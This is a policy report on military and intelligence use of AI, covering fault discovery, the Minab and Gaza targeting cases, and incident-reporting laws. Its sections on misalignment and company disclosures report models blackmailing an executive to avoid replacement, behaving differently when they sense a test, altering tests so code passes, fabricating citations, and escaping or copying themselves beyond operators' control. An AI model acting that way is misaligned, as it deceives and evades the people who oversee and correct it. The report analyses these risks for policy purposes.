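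The public learned of the test results quickly, but the faults remained. In 2002, AccessWDUN reported DOT&E's finding that crews were working around many well-known, unfixed flaws, for example by flying only in perfect weather. Cook, a DOT&E official, argues in *Perspectives on Acquisition, Test, and Early Fielding of UAV Systems* that sending drones to war early affected how fast they matured. The services had to develop the immature version already in use alongside the one they had meant to buy, and most programme leaders avoided testing complete missions. If Cook is right, early use can delay the repair of the faults it reveals.

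General US rules for small commercial drones took effect in August 2016, 17 years after the Kosovo war. Small drones were already affordable by then, so civilians had been waiting for permission. The rules apply to drones under 55 pounds. A Predator is about as big as a light aeroplane, so civilian operators probably learned little from its faults.

### EternalBlue

EternalBlue was a tool that used a flaw in Microsoft Windows to break into computers. Former employees told The Washington Post that the NSA used it for more than five years (*NSA never intended for its hacking tool to get out*, reprinted in the Daily Herald). Some officials thought the flaw so dangerous that they discussed telling Microsoft. But the tool was also very productive, and a former official called the intelligence it brought in "unreal", according to IBTimes UK's *Did the NSA know it was hacked?*.

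The NSA's lead had nothing to do with price. It knew about a flaw that Microsoft did not, and it would stay ahead until somebody else found the flaw or stole the tool. International Business Times' *WannaCry Ransomware Attack* and The Next Web's *NSA knew about the vulnerability exploited by NotPetya for over 5 years* (2017) describe what happened in 2017:

- Early in the year, the NSA told Microsoft about the flaw, after learning of the theft.
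- In March, Microsoft issued a patch.
- In April, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the tool, and criminals used it to mine cryptocurrency on other people's computers.
- In May, criminals used a modified version to spread WannaCry, which locked people's files and demanded payment. It hit machines in more than 150 countries, including some in hospitals.
- In June, another attack, NotPetya, exploited the same flaw.

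WannaCry infected more than 300,000 computers, according to SC Magazine's *Global outcry following NSA's handling of hacking tool which led to WannaCry*. Specialists could study the NSA's hacking tool for about a month between its publication and the attack, but most people first heard of it when the attack made the news. Windows users had been exposed to the flaw it exploited for more than five years, and had only two months to install the patch before WannaCry.

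The US government has a formal process for deciding whether to disclose a software flaw or keep it secret. According to Schneier's *WannaCry and Vulnerabilities*, the NSA's director said the agency disclosed 91% of the flaws it found. That figure counts every flaw equally, so it would be just as high if the agency kept only the most dangerous ones. Schneier adds that many of America's own national security systems ran the vulnerable software. Fortune (2017) reported that senior officials defended the process as extremely careful without confirming that the leaked tool was the NSA's, and that Microsoft compared the leak to the theft of Tomahawk missiles.

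EternalBlue is well known only because somebody stole and published it. The NSA may have kept other tools secret for just as long without any harm to the public, so this one case isn't enough to estimate how often secrecy leads to harm.

### The Navy's reactors and the Army's

The submarine USS Nautilus first sailed under nuclear power in January 1955. The first large American nuclear plant for civilian electricity, at Shippingport in Pennsylvania, began supplying power almost three years later, in December 1957. According to HistoryNet, the Navy's preference for pressurised water reactors led to similar designs in civilian power stations.

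The Navy has long said that no accident in its reactors has ever harmed people or the environment. Admiral Hyman Rickover, who ran the programme for decades, interviewed officers himself before they could train to run a reactor. Secrecy makes the Navy's record hard for outsiders to check. No civilian customer bought submarine reactors, so there is no civilian price to compare with what the Navy paid. The case is therefore good evidence that a military buyer can insist on safety, but weaker evidence of how much extra it will pay.

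SL-1 was a prototype in Idaho for small reactors that the Army wanted at remote bases. On 3 January 1961, three men were preparing to restart it when one of them pulled out the central control rod by hand. The reactor exploded, killing all three. The rod had a history of sticking, according to Idaho National Laboratory.

The people in charge of SL-1 had to save money even though the reactor was built for national security. Atomic Insights' *Accident Consequences* describes a project with weak managers, too little money and too few staff. The managers said after the accident that they had not known about the sticking rods, although the records described the problem. The civilian contractor that ran SL-1 had no supervisor there on the night of the accident. According to the official investigation, quoted in the encyclopaedia article *SL-1*, officials had thought that adding the contractor's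 supervisors at night for routine work would partly defeat the purpose of running the reactor with only military staff.

The response was fast and mostly public. The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency responsible for SL-1, set up an investigation the next day. It also immediately surveyed the country's 47 licensed reactors to check their shutdown procedures. Newspapers followed the story for about two weeks, according to Idaho National Laboratory (2024). Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (1961) printed the investigators' report before its hearings that June. A supervisor at another reactor on the Idaho site recalled that procedures there grew from two pages into thick books.

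### The cases compared

| Case | Price premium | Head start over civilian use | First serious failures | Who learned of them, and when | Benefit to civilians |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated circuits | About double for 1950s semiconductors | 2 years to the first product, 5 to a civilian majority | Faulty lots during testing | Makers during production, other engineers by November 1965 | Cheaper chips and a published way to test them |
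| Predator | None evident | 17 years from Kosovo to general rules for small drones | About 20 aircraft lost, poor results in rain and at night | Crews at once, the public in 2001 | Little evidence of any |
| EternalBlue | None | More than 5 years | Theft of the tool, then criminal attacks in 2017 | The NSA years before, Microsoft in early 2017, most of the public in May | A patch two months before WannaCry |
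| Naval reactors | No civilian price to compare | Almost 3 years | No harmful reactor accident, by the Navy's account | The Navy, with much of the detail still secret | A design that civilian power stations adopted |
| SL-1 | None, and money was short | None, since civilian plants already existed | An explosion that killed three in January 1961 | The Commission at once, the press within days, Congress by June | Checks on 47 reactors and stricter procedures |

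The chips are the only case that tests the price formula, even roughly. The longest leads, with the Predator and EternalBlue, came from permission and secrecy, which would have been hard to predict from a buyer's budget.

How well these purchases ended depended less on price than on whether the organisation that found a fault wanted it fixed. A bad chip could kill Apollo's astronauts, so MIT told the manufacturers everything it could. The NSA would have lost one of its best tools if it had told Microsoft about the Windows flaw. When a Predator crashed, the Air Force lost a cheap aircraft and no pilot, so it could tolerate faults that would have grounded a bomber.

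It also mattered whether that organisation could stop anything. MIT could refuse 5,000 chips or drop a supplier, but the Air Force could keep flying after DOT&E published a harsh report. MIT also accepted some chips on waivers, which is relevant because Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board can now waive requirements for AI. An official who grants such a waiver could at least record it, so that testers know which systems to watch.

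### How far this applies to commercial AI

Commercial firms made the chips too, and private inventors were ahead of the state. Jack Kilby of Texas Instruments built the first working integrated circuit in 1958 without government money, although he knew the armed forces were interested. Bell Labs invented the transistor and told the military about it only a week before the public, because it feared officials would classify the invention.

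The larger difference is the government's power as a customer. In 1962, it bought every chip on the market, so a maker that ignored its complaints had no other customer. By 1973, it bought only 6% of American semiconductors. Manufacturers became reluctant to make chips to military standards of toughness and reliability, according to Slomovic, and the Pentagon struggled to keep up with the newest technology. In 1979, it started its own programme to develop faster chips, and the programme's cost grew from about $200 million to nearly $1 billion. Intel refused to take part, partly because secrecy rules might have kept it from selling the results.

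AI companies have many other customers, so the Pentagon's position today looks more like its position in 1973 than in 1962. It can still threaten a supplier, as it did with Anthropic, but it used those threats to get restrictions removed. It may not account for a large enough share of a developer's sales to get the developer to retrain a model when soldiers find a fault in it.

The Apollo engineers' habit of reporting every fault would also be harder to copy. Anthropic could not see what the department typed into Claude, so it would have learned of a fault in classified work only if someone in the department reported it. Such a report could help all of a developer's customers, because every copy of an AI model is the same, whereas a chip fault often affected a single lot. If an intelligence agency finds that a commercial model misreads a certain kind of document, the public's copies probably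 misread it too, just as everybody's copy of Windows had the flaw that the NSA was using. This is less true of models such as Claude Gov, whose special training may give them faults of their own.

The NSA's work with Mythos raises the EternalBlue problem more directly, because the model finds flaws in software that civilians also use. The agency must again choose between reporting each flaw and keeping it secret. This time it is unlikely to have five years before someone else has the flaw too. Other companies had models with similar abilities about four months after the NSA got Mythos, and anyone with such a model might find the same flaw without stealing anything.

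## Predicting where the first AI incidents occur and who learns of them

An AI incident is an event in which a system's fault or misuse causes harm or nearly does. The first people to find a fault may keep it to themselves, as the NSA did for over five years with the Windows flaw behind EternalBlue. An assessor therefore needs separate dates for when each kind of fault first occurs and when people who could fix it or protect themselves find out. The first date depends mostly on exposure, the number of uses in which the fault could occur, and the second depends on who can see the damage and whether they tell anyone.

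### Common faults and rare ones

Suppose, hypothetically, that an intelligence agency starts using an AI system on day 0 and uses it 500 times a day. The developer releases the system commercially on day 730, and customers then use it a million times a day. Let *q* be the chance that a particular fault occurs in one use, *n* the agency's uses per day and *H* its head start in days. The chance that the fault occurs at the agency before the release is

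1 − (1 − *q*)^(*nH*), which is very close to 1 − e^(−*qnH*).

The agency makes 365,000 uses in its two years. Customers make as many in the first nine hours.

| The fault occurs once in | Average wait at the agency | Chance it occurs there before release | Average wait among customers after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 uses | 20 days | Over 99.9% | 14 minutes |
| 100,000 uses | 200 days | 97% | 2.4 hours |
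| 1 million uses | 5.5 years | 31% | 1 day |
| 10 million uses | 55 years | 3.6% | 10 days |

Through early secret use, the agency therefore meets the common faults first and leaves most of the rare ones to the public. It has an even chance of meeting a fault before release if the fault occurs about once in 530,000 uses. If the head start or the number of daily uses doubled, it would have the same chance of meeting a fault that occurs about once in a million uses. A shorter head start lowers the chance of meeting any given fault. The NSA had Mythos about four months before similar models became widely available. At 500 uses a day, that is only 60,000 uses, which gives a 45% chance of meeting a one-in-100,000 fault.

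A clean record at the agency is weak evidence that the system is safe to release. If a particular fault never occurs in 365,000 uses, the agency can be 95% confident only that it occurs less than once in about 122,000 uses. At that rate, customers would encounter it eight times a day.

The formula treats every use as an independent chance for the fault to occur, but many faults need a trigger, such as an out-of-date record or an unusual dialect. An agency that examines the same 200 military bases every day uses the system often but meets few new triggers, so an assessor should count different situations instead of uses where possible. Some triggers exist only in secret work, and faults that need them will never appear among customers, however many there are.

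People also have to notice the fault. If the agency's staff recognise one occurrence in five, they will take 1,000 days on average to recognise the one-in-100,000 fault, which is 270 days after the system goes on sale. Customers might recognise only one occurrence in a hundred, but with ten occurrences a day they would still recognise the fault about ten days after release. The public would then learn of it around day 740, although it had probably been spoiling the agency's work since about day 200. At the same rate of recognition, customers would take nearly three years after release to recognise the one-in-10-million fault.

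### When each use matters more

After the release, customers in the example use the system 2,000 times as often as the agency does. The agency's use therefore causes as much expected harm as all the customers' use if each fault in its work is 2,000 times as harmful as one in theirs. The difference could easily be greater than that if the agency uses the system to help choose what to bomb and most customers use it to draft emails.

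Before the release, all the harm falls on the agency and the people it acts against. Suppose the one-in-10-million fault kills 100 people whenever it occurs at the agency. There is a 96% chance that the fault doesn't occur in the two years, so a plan based only on the most likely outcome would allow for no deaths, even though the average toll is about 3.7.

High stakes also make it harder to learn from experience. When mistakes do little harm, an organisation can wait for three or four of them, see a pattern and correct it. If a single mistake can kill a hundred people, the first one is already the disaster that the safety margin was supposed to prevent.

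High-stakes faults are not always easier to see. A missile that hits the wrong building leaves wreckage and witnesses, but a system that wrongly dismisses an intercepted message as unimportant leaves outsiders no evidence of the mistake, even if an attack follows.

Military use also comes in bursts. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war and 13,000 in the first month. That month averaged about 430 targets a day, close to the 500 uses in the example. A fault that affects one target in a thousand might not appear in months of peacetime exercises, but commanders should expect it on the first day of a war like that one.

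### Why military conditions could make faults likelier

So far the example has assumed that a fault is equally likely wherever the system runs. *Off Target* (CNAS, 2026), by Caleb Withers, Jay Kim and Ethan Chiu, gives reasons to doubt this. It reviews published research on misalignment, or AI that pursues the wrong aims. It includes no new experiments, so its claims about military use are inferences from evidence that others gathered elsewhere.

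Misalignment differs from ordinary unreliability. Making an unreliable system more capable usually helps, but if a targeting system has learned to look for the wrong things, greater capability may only make it better at finding them. An unreliable system may also correct its own mistakes, while a misaligned one may keep working towards the wrong end and even counteract attempts to correct it.

Tests can miss a fault that appears only when conditions change. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent to reach a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of an obstacle course. When they put the coin elsewhere, the agent ignored it and went to the right. It had learned the wrong goal but still succeeded throughout its training, so no number of further runs on the original courses would have exposed the fault.

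Conditions change more in war than in most settings, and an enemy deliberately creates situations that a system has not encountered. Withers and his co-authors add that secret work often requires a model to withhold information, deceive an adversary or support the use of force. Developers mostly train models to be helpful, honest and harmless, so a military model has to learn when the usual rules do not apply. More speculatively, models may imitate the many stories in their training data about military AI turning on its operators.

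These effects would have to be fairly strong to reverse the result for rare faults. The one-in-10-million fault would need to be 19 times as common at the agency as elsewhere to have an even chance of occurring there before the release. Nobody knows whether the true multiple is 2 or 200. According to the CNAS paper, researchers have done little work on whether military settings make models more likely to misbehave.

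The laboratory evidence that the CNAS authors rely on also has limits. In an Anthropic experiment, leading models that faced replacement regularly blackmailed an executive whose affair they had discovered in his emails. Critics called the scenarios unrealistic, and the CNAS authors accept that misbehaviour in actual use had so far been less severe. But models may also behave better because they recognise a test. In some of Anthropic's tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 indicated over 80% of the time that it might be under evaluation, against less than 10% for its predecessor. When Anthropic suppressed the parts of the model linked to this awareness, the model misbehaved more. A model could therefore behave well in an agency's tests and worse in operations.

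Withers and his co-authors think national security agencies may be the first to have a model copy itself to outside computers where its operators cannot shut it down. A model needs strong hacking skills to do this, and these agencies are the most likely to deploy the models that are best at hacking. The chance of such an incident depends more on what the model can do and which networks it can reach than on how often it is used. But AI companies run their own models before any agency does, so they might face this problem even earlier.

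### Target selection in Gaza

Israel's army used two AI systems, Gospel and Lavender, to help find targets in Gaza. Gospel mainly recommends buildings, and Lavender picks out people. Sullivan describes a rise from 50 targets a year to 100 a day. Prospect reports that the army used Lavender to label nearly 37,000 Palestinians as Hamas militants, with very little human input.

Most of what the public knows about Lavender comes from six Israeli intelligence officers who spoke anonymously to +972 Magazine, which published their account in April 2024, six months into the war. They said that staff checked a sample of several hundred names by hand and found that Lavender was right about 90% of the time, and that the army then approved its wide use. The army denied using AI to identify terrorists and said the system was a database that helped analysts cross-check intelligence.

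If the officers are right, Lavender wrongly marked about 3,700 people, though not everyone it marked became the target of a strike. At that error rate, anyone checking the names would expect to find a mistake within the first ten or so. The army would therefore have known the error rate before it started using the system widely, and early use did not reveal the fault. Outsiders learned of the errors from officers who talked about them.

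Outsiders cannot check the error rate, so it remains an allegation. Sullivan thinks the systems' real performance is impossible to determine, partly because armies have institutional reasons to record a strike as correct. Even an accurate count of wrong names would not show how many people died because of them, since an analyst might have caught some errors and a strike on a correctly identified militant can also kill civilians.

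The same difficulty arose on a smaller scale in 2024, when a US strike in Iraq killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. Prospect reports that Airwars, which investigates civilian casualties, later confirmed that the US had used AI in its targeting. A family knows at once that it has lost someone, but it cannot see what software the attackers used. Evidence that AI was used also does not show that it caused the mistake.

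### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the Iran war, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that a UN fact-finding mission attributed the strike to the United States and counted 157 dead, 123 of them children. Other counts differ slightly, and some are higher. The mission found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime.

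The Pentagon had still not published its own findings by 26 November, so the best account of what went wrong comes from leaks. Put together, the reports describe this sequence:

1. The school stood on land that had belonged to a compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Satellite images from 2013 show a single compound, and images from three years later show a fence and a separate entrance for the school, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*.
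2. Some US analysts noticed the changes years before the strike. Nobody put them into the main database used for targeting, according to Chennamkulath (2026), in *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*.
3. The Maven targeting system included the site among those it recommended for attack on the first day.
4. Some staff at US Central Command, which ran the war, trusted Maven's recommendations too much. Specialists in preventing civilian harm did not assess the site.

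The last two steps come from a Bloomberg investigation, which EconoTimes and Chennamkulath summarise. Bloomberg's sources, who had taken part in the Pentagon's internal review, did not say that Maven ordered the strike. Retired general David Petraeus believes a person made the final decision.

In March, former military officials had given a different explanation in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, saying that people had failed to keep the data up to date. A human reviewer who saw only the old record would have had little reason to doubt it. A Ukrainian drone maker with no inside knowledge told Military Times, in a report carried by Air Force Times, that the strike looked to him like a failure of targeting and that AI was not the main problem.

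The two accounts mostly agree on the facts. Both start from an old record that people had failed to correct, which could have led to the same strike without AI. Sullivan cites military research that traces about half of civilian harm incidents between 2007 and 2012 to misidentification. AI may have made the mistake less likely to be caught. Bloomberg's sources said Maven cut work on target lists from hours to minutes. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) describes an earlier demonstration in which Maven let a team of 20 do targeting work that had taken 2,000 people in 2003. With a hundredth as many people involved, there is less chance that one of them will remember that a base now has a school beside it.

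#### What Claude did

Early reports blamed a chatbot. The Decoder reported that Claude, running inside Maven, had suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. A source close to Anthropic denied this in Channel 4 News' *Inside Anthropic’s battle with the Pentagon*, saying that the military used Claude extensively in Iran but that Claude did not draw up lists of targets. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that answer, but heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* also concluded that a chatbot apparently played no decisive part in selecting the target.

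*Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (Olson, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that Central Command used Claude for intelligence assessments, identifying targets and simulating battles. Identifying a target could mean anything from summarising a report about a building to proposing a strike on it, so these accounts may conflict less than they seem to. Senior officials have confirmed that Maven helped choose targets in the war, according to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026). The claim that Maven recommended the school as a target comes from anonymous insiders, and there is no good evidence that Claude picked it.

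#### Who knew, and when

The public learned of the destruction immediately, but information about its causes emerged very slowly. People in Minab posted videos and photographs straight after the strike. Within a week, Human Rights Watch (2026) had verified 14 of them and compared satellite images of the site. US officials soon told The New York Times that an inquiry had found the US responsible. Publicly, Hegseth said only that "we're still investigating", and Central Command declined to say whether AI was involved, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported on 11 March.

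A source told CNN that government officials knew within days how the mistake had happened, according to The New Arab. Bloomberg published its detailed account of Maven's role in late September, nearly seven months after the strike. If both reports are right, secrecy caused almost all of the delay. Meanwhile, Airwars worked for months to record the victims' names and ages, and the Associated Press used those records in an investigation, according to Airwars' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike*.

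Central Command seems to have acted on the lesson without first publishing it. By September, it had tightened its targeting procedures and was using more AI to check intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). People near its next targets benefit from these changes even if nobody announces them, but other users of similar software need to hear about them to benefit. Semafor notes that Maven is built on Gotham, a Palantir product that police forces and private companies have used. Those users could also trust a recommendation based on a ten-year-old record.

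An attack that kills more than 100 children attracts more attention than most mistakes. Other mistaken targets among the 13,000 may have included empty warehouses or men unknown outside their villages. Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk lay in "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards". Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots* (2026) found little evidence that the Pentagon was monitoring the effects of its AI tools. A former senior official who had worked on deploying AI in combat thought urgency might be the reason. Without such checks, even the military may not know how often its systems are wrong.

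### Boats and aircraft in US trials

Trials should reveal faults before anyone relies on a system, and two Navy tests in 2025 did. In July, a drone boat stalled off California. While officials were trying to fix a software glitch, a second drone boat hit the first boat's side and jumped over its deck. Weeks earlier, a drone boat under tow had suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat, throwing its captain into the sea. He was rescued and declined medical attention, according to StratNews Global.

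Reuters revealed the collision on 20 August, about a month after it happened, using videos it had obtained and interviews with a dozen people who knew the programme. The trade press had already reported the accident with the support boat. The public learned of the collision through a leak, while the Navy's contractors knew of the faults on the spot. By contrast, the Pentagon's own testing office had published the Predator drone's poor test results.

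The video clearly shows the collision, but the cause is less certain. A source blamed both accidents on software failures and human error, including poor communication between the boats' own systems and separate software for autonomous control. Two companies, Saronic and BlackSea, had built the boats that collided. Communication faults like these are easy to miss when each company tests its own product alone, so joint tests would have been more useful than separate ones, even if there were fewer of them.

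The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* describes tests in which AI targeting tools sometimes made things up. It also describes earlier experiments with AI assistants in fighter jets, where at least one pilot switched the assistant off before it could help. Few faults will surface in a tool that pilots switch off, so an assessor should count how often it is used rather than how many aircraft carry it.

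According to the same article, Emil Michael said that fewer than 50,000 of the Pentagon's 3 million staff had used AI in their work, presumably before GenAI.mil gained its 1.7 million users. If each of those users now makes one request a day, the platform alone has more daily uses than all the commercial customers in the hypothetical example. The Pentagon should therefore soon encounter even rare faults in ordinary office tasks, although the public has mostly had the same models for longer. Exposure remains small for the specialist uses where a mistake could kill someone.

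| Case | Best-established facts | Alleged or disputed | How the public found out | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lavender in Gaza | The army used software to help find targets | One name in ten was wrong, and people checked very little | Intelligence officers spoke to a magazine | 6 months from the start of the war |
| US strike in Iraq, 2024 | A student died, and Airwars confirmed the use of AI | Whether AI caused the mistake | An outside investigation | Probably over a year |
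| School in Minab | The strike killed over 150 people, and Maven helped choose targets in the war | Maven recommended the school, and staff trusted it too much | Videos for the strike, leaks for AI's part | Same day for the strike, nearly 7 months for AI's part |
| Navy drone boats | Two boats collided in a test | The exact mix of software and human error | Videos and interviews obtained by reporters | About a month |

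In all of these cases, people first learned of AI's role from sources other than official reports. They learned soonest when video showed the AI system itself failing. The videos from Minab showed a ruined school, but not how the military had chosen it as a target.

### What incident databases record

Public databases of AI incidents include military cases. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, runs one that collects incidents from news reports. Its entry on the Navy's boats, *US Navy's Autonomous Drone Fleet Faces AI Failures and Accidents During Testing* (2025), has the same date as the Reuters story. AI writes the summaries, which carry a notice that they should not be treated as the OECD's official view.

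The entry for Minab shows why the notice is needed. According to OECD's *US Military Uses Palantir AI System in Iran War* (2026), dated 14 April, Maven "directly contributed to a lethal strike on a civilian target". The entry came five months before Bloomberg's account of the internal review, and the Pentagon has still not published a finding. The entry may turn out to be right, but it cites a news article as the reason for calling the strike an AI incident, so an assessor who treats the article and the entry as two sources counts the same evidence twice.

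Such a database gives a minimum number of military incidents but cannot show how common they are, because it includes an incident only after a journalist has found it. Weapons that hit buildings will appear more often than software that sorts intercepted messages, even if both fail equally often. After two years, an assessor should expect few or no entries for a classified tool, whether it works well or badly.

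The public record probably also understates AI's part in the incidents it does contain. A database can list a bombing as an AI incident only if someone reveals that the attackers used AI. Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn in *AI Decision Support Systems* that software that recommends targets or courses of action already shapes lethal decisions but has attracted little scrutiny. When a person makes the final choice, an investigator may record human error without asking what the software recommended.

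### Faults that became public through companies

Faults in commercial products usually become known faster, and developers disclose some of them themselves. CNAS cites OpenAI's report that GPT-5 sometimes knowingly invented facts and citations, or claimed to have done things it had not, in conversations chosen to resemble real use. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 occasionally altered tests to make its code appear to work. An agency planning to use either model could read about these faults before it began.

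In 2026, more worrying incidents took place inside the companies. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported in August that the government and AI companies were working on secret safety measures. In November, it also became public that Anthropic and OpenAI had had trouble containing their unreleased models. If a model had escaped control on a classified network in the same months, its operators would have had strong reasons to say nothing, so the laboratory incidents did not necessarily happen first just because they became public first.

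Judging by the number of uses, developers should encounter most faults before an agency does. Suppose staff at the developer in the example use the system 10,000 times a day for 180 days before anyone else gets it. That is 1.8 million uses, about five times as many as the agency makes in two years. The staff should encounter the one-in-100,000 fault after about ten days, and they have a 16% chance of encountering the one-in-10-million fault, compared with less than 4% for the agency.

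If the developer warns the agency about that rare fault, the agency doesn't have to find it on its own, which would take 55 years on average at 500 uses a day. A warning would help less with a fault like the one in Minab, because the outdated record was in the military's own database, where testing at an AI company would not have found it.

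## Finding which civilian AI laws apply

Several civilian laws require AI companies to report serious incidents, but most of them exempt national security in some way. The exemptions differ a good deal, and some leave a developer with duties even when its only customer is an intelligence agency. For any given law, an assessor needs answers to these questions:

1. Does it bind the developer, the product or the user? A duty on the developer can apply whoever the customer is, but a duty on users is worth little if the user is exempt.
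2. Do the duties begin at training, at the developer's own internal use, or when someone outside the company first gets the model? If they begin only at public release, supplying a model to a single agency never triggers them.
3. Does the national security exemption depend on who uses the model, what they use it for, or what kind of harm results?

### European law

The European Union's AI Act binds companies that supply AI systems and organisations that use them. Under Article 2(3), the Act does not apply "where and in so far" as people supply or use a system "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes" (reprinted in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*). The exemption applies whether a ministry or a private contractor does the work.

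The Act therefore does not cover a targeting system built for one army. If an army buys a chatbot that is also sold to the public, the Act still covers the chatbot, except when the army uses it for defence. According to Recital 24, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, a company that supplies a system for both defence and civilian purposes must make it comply with the Act. A police force that uses an army's object-recognition software for ordinary policing, even temporarily, must make sure that the software complies.

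The exclusion refers to AI systems, but the Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, the kind that chatbots run on. A lawyer could argue that a developer still has duties under those rules when it supplies such a model only to a European defence ministry. The developer could reply that Article 2(3) also preserves member states' powers over national security. A model that an American company supplies only to the NSA would probably be outside the Act even without an exemption, because most of the Act's duties begin when a company puts a product on the European market or someone starts using it there.

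Users of high-risk systems who identify a serious incident must tell the supplier, and the supplier must tell the authorities, normally within 15 days. A defence ministry has no such duty when it uses the system for defence, so the supplier may never hear of the incident. Civilian users don't have to report incidents yet either. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the Act in July 2026, and The National Law Review reported that the high-risk duties will now start in December 2027 at the earliest.

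The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened an AI convention for signature in 2024. The convention requires countries that ratify it to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when public bodies or companies use AI. It does not cover national defence. Countries also need not apply it to other national security work, on the understanding that they still obey international law, including human rights law. The convention does not require developers to report incidents at an intelligence agency.

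### California and New York

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the text in a database of AI laws, shows that the law applies to developers of frontier models, defined as those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A developer deploys a model by making it "available to a third party for use". An intelligence agency is a third party, so supplying a model only to the NSA triggers the same duties as a public launch.

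The developer must then publish a report that includes the model's intended uses. A developer with revenue above $500 million a year must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk. A new version of Anthropic's Claude Gov would need such a report if it counted as a new or "substantially modified" model. Anthropic could redact details to protect national security, but it would have to keep the full version for five years and, where possible, explain what it had removed.

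Supplying a model mainly for development or evaluation does not count as deployment. This exception probably covers the NSA's examination of unreleased models, as long as the agency is mainly testing them. If its hackers started using a model in operations, the developer would have a hard time relying on the exception.

SB 53 has no general exemption for military use. Instead, it leaves "lawful activity of the federal government" out of its definition of catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The model must also have helped to make or release a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control. Developers must report four kinds of critical safety incident, and the exclusion affects only two of them:

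| Incident that a developer must report | Does the exclusion for lawful federal activity apply? |
|---|---|
| Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and a person dies or is injured | No |
| A catastrophic risk results in harm | Yes |
| People lose control of the model, and someone dies or is injured | No |
| The model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | Yes |

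New York's RAISE Act, as amended by the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), takes effect on 1 January 2027. It uses the same definitions of deployment, catastrophic risk and critical safety incident as California's SB 53. However, the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *New York Amends the RAISE Act* that RAISE covers only models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York, while SB 53 has no explicit territorial limit. A model trained in California and used only at the NSA's headquarters in Maryland could therefore come under SB 53 but not RAISE.

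Both states decide which models to cover by the amount of compute used to train them, which may leave a gap for a buyer who ignores cost. Ord cites research in which ten times as much inference compute improved results as much as 3 to 10 times as much training compute, although the gains often levelled off after a few tenfold increases. If an agency used 100 times the usual inference compute to run a model trained with 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the states' threshold, the model could, on those figures, perform like one trained with at least 1.8 × 10^26 operations, but neither state would treat it as a frontier model.

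### Whether a developer must report a classified incident

Suppose an agency runs a commercial frontier model on a classified network and something goes badly wrong. Whether SB 53 requires the developer to report it depends on the details:

- The model escapes the agency's control, shuts down a hospital's computers, and a patient dies. This is a loss of control that caused a death, so the developer must report it. The exclusion for federal activity doesn't apply.
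- The model escapes in the same way but nobody is hurt. The developer probably has nothing to report, unless the model also deceived the developer or caused more than $1 billion in damage.
- The model deceives the agency's staff to get around their monitoring. The law mentions only deception of the developer, so this alone is not a reportable incident, even though the agency's staff may be the only people watching.
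- The model recommends a school as a target, an officer approves the strike, and 150 people die. The number of deaths is high enough, but the officer's approval probably counts as meaningful human oversight. If it was only a formality, the answer would turn on whether the strike was lawful.

The last case resembles the strike on a school in Minab, although there is no good evidence that a frontier model chose the target. The UN mission had grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, so the exclusion for lawful activity might not have applied. But the developer of a model used in the strike would have had to decide that its own customer had acted illegally before reporting on that basis.

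Reporting also depends on the developer learning of the incident. SB 53 gives a developer 15 days from discovering an incident to report it to California's Office of Emergency Services, but does not require customers to tell the developer anything. Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon typed into Claude. Engineers working inside an agency, like those Anthropic placed at the NSA, might see an incident themselves, but their clearances would limit whom they could tell.

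New York's deadline is 72 hours, a period that can start when the developer has enough facts for a "reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred. A detailed news report might provide enough. The law firm Wiley, in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, sees the difference between the states as another source of tension with the Trump administration's efforts to replace state rules with federal ones.

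In California, a developer's contract with a federal body can remove the duty to report, because SB 53 does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with such a contract. An agency could therefore insist on a clause forbidding the report. RAISE has no such exception, but a developer would still have to obey federal secrecy law. SB 53 also protects employees responsible for handling incident risks if they report certain dangers to a federal authority. That may be the safer route for an engineer with a clearance, although this protection again does not cover dangers from lawful federal activity.

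The public would learn little from a report. California and New York both exempt these reports from their public records laws and plan to publish only anonymised annual summaries that omit anything that would compromise national security. California's maximum penalty for failing to report is $1 million, which is half a percent of one of the Pentagon's $200 million AI contracts. New York can fine a developer up to $3 million for repeated violations.

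### Federal rules for civilian agencies

The White House's Office of Management and Budget issued rules in April 2025 on how federal agencies use AI. They bind the agency using the AI, whoever made the model. For high-impact uses, where AI output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety, an agency must test the system before using it, assess its effects and monitor it afterwards.

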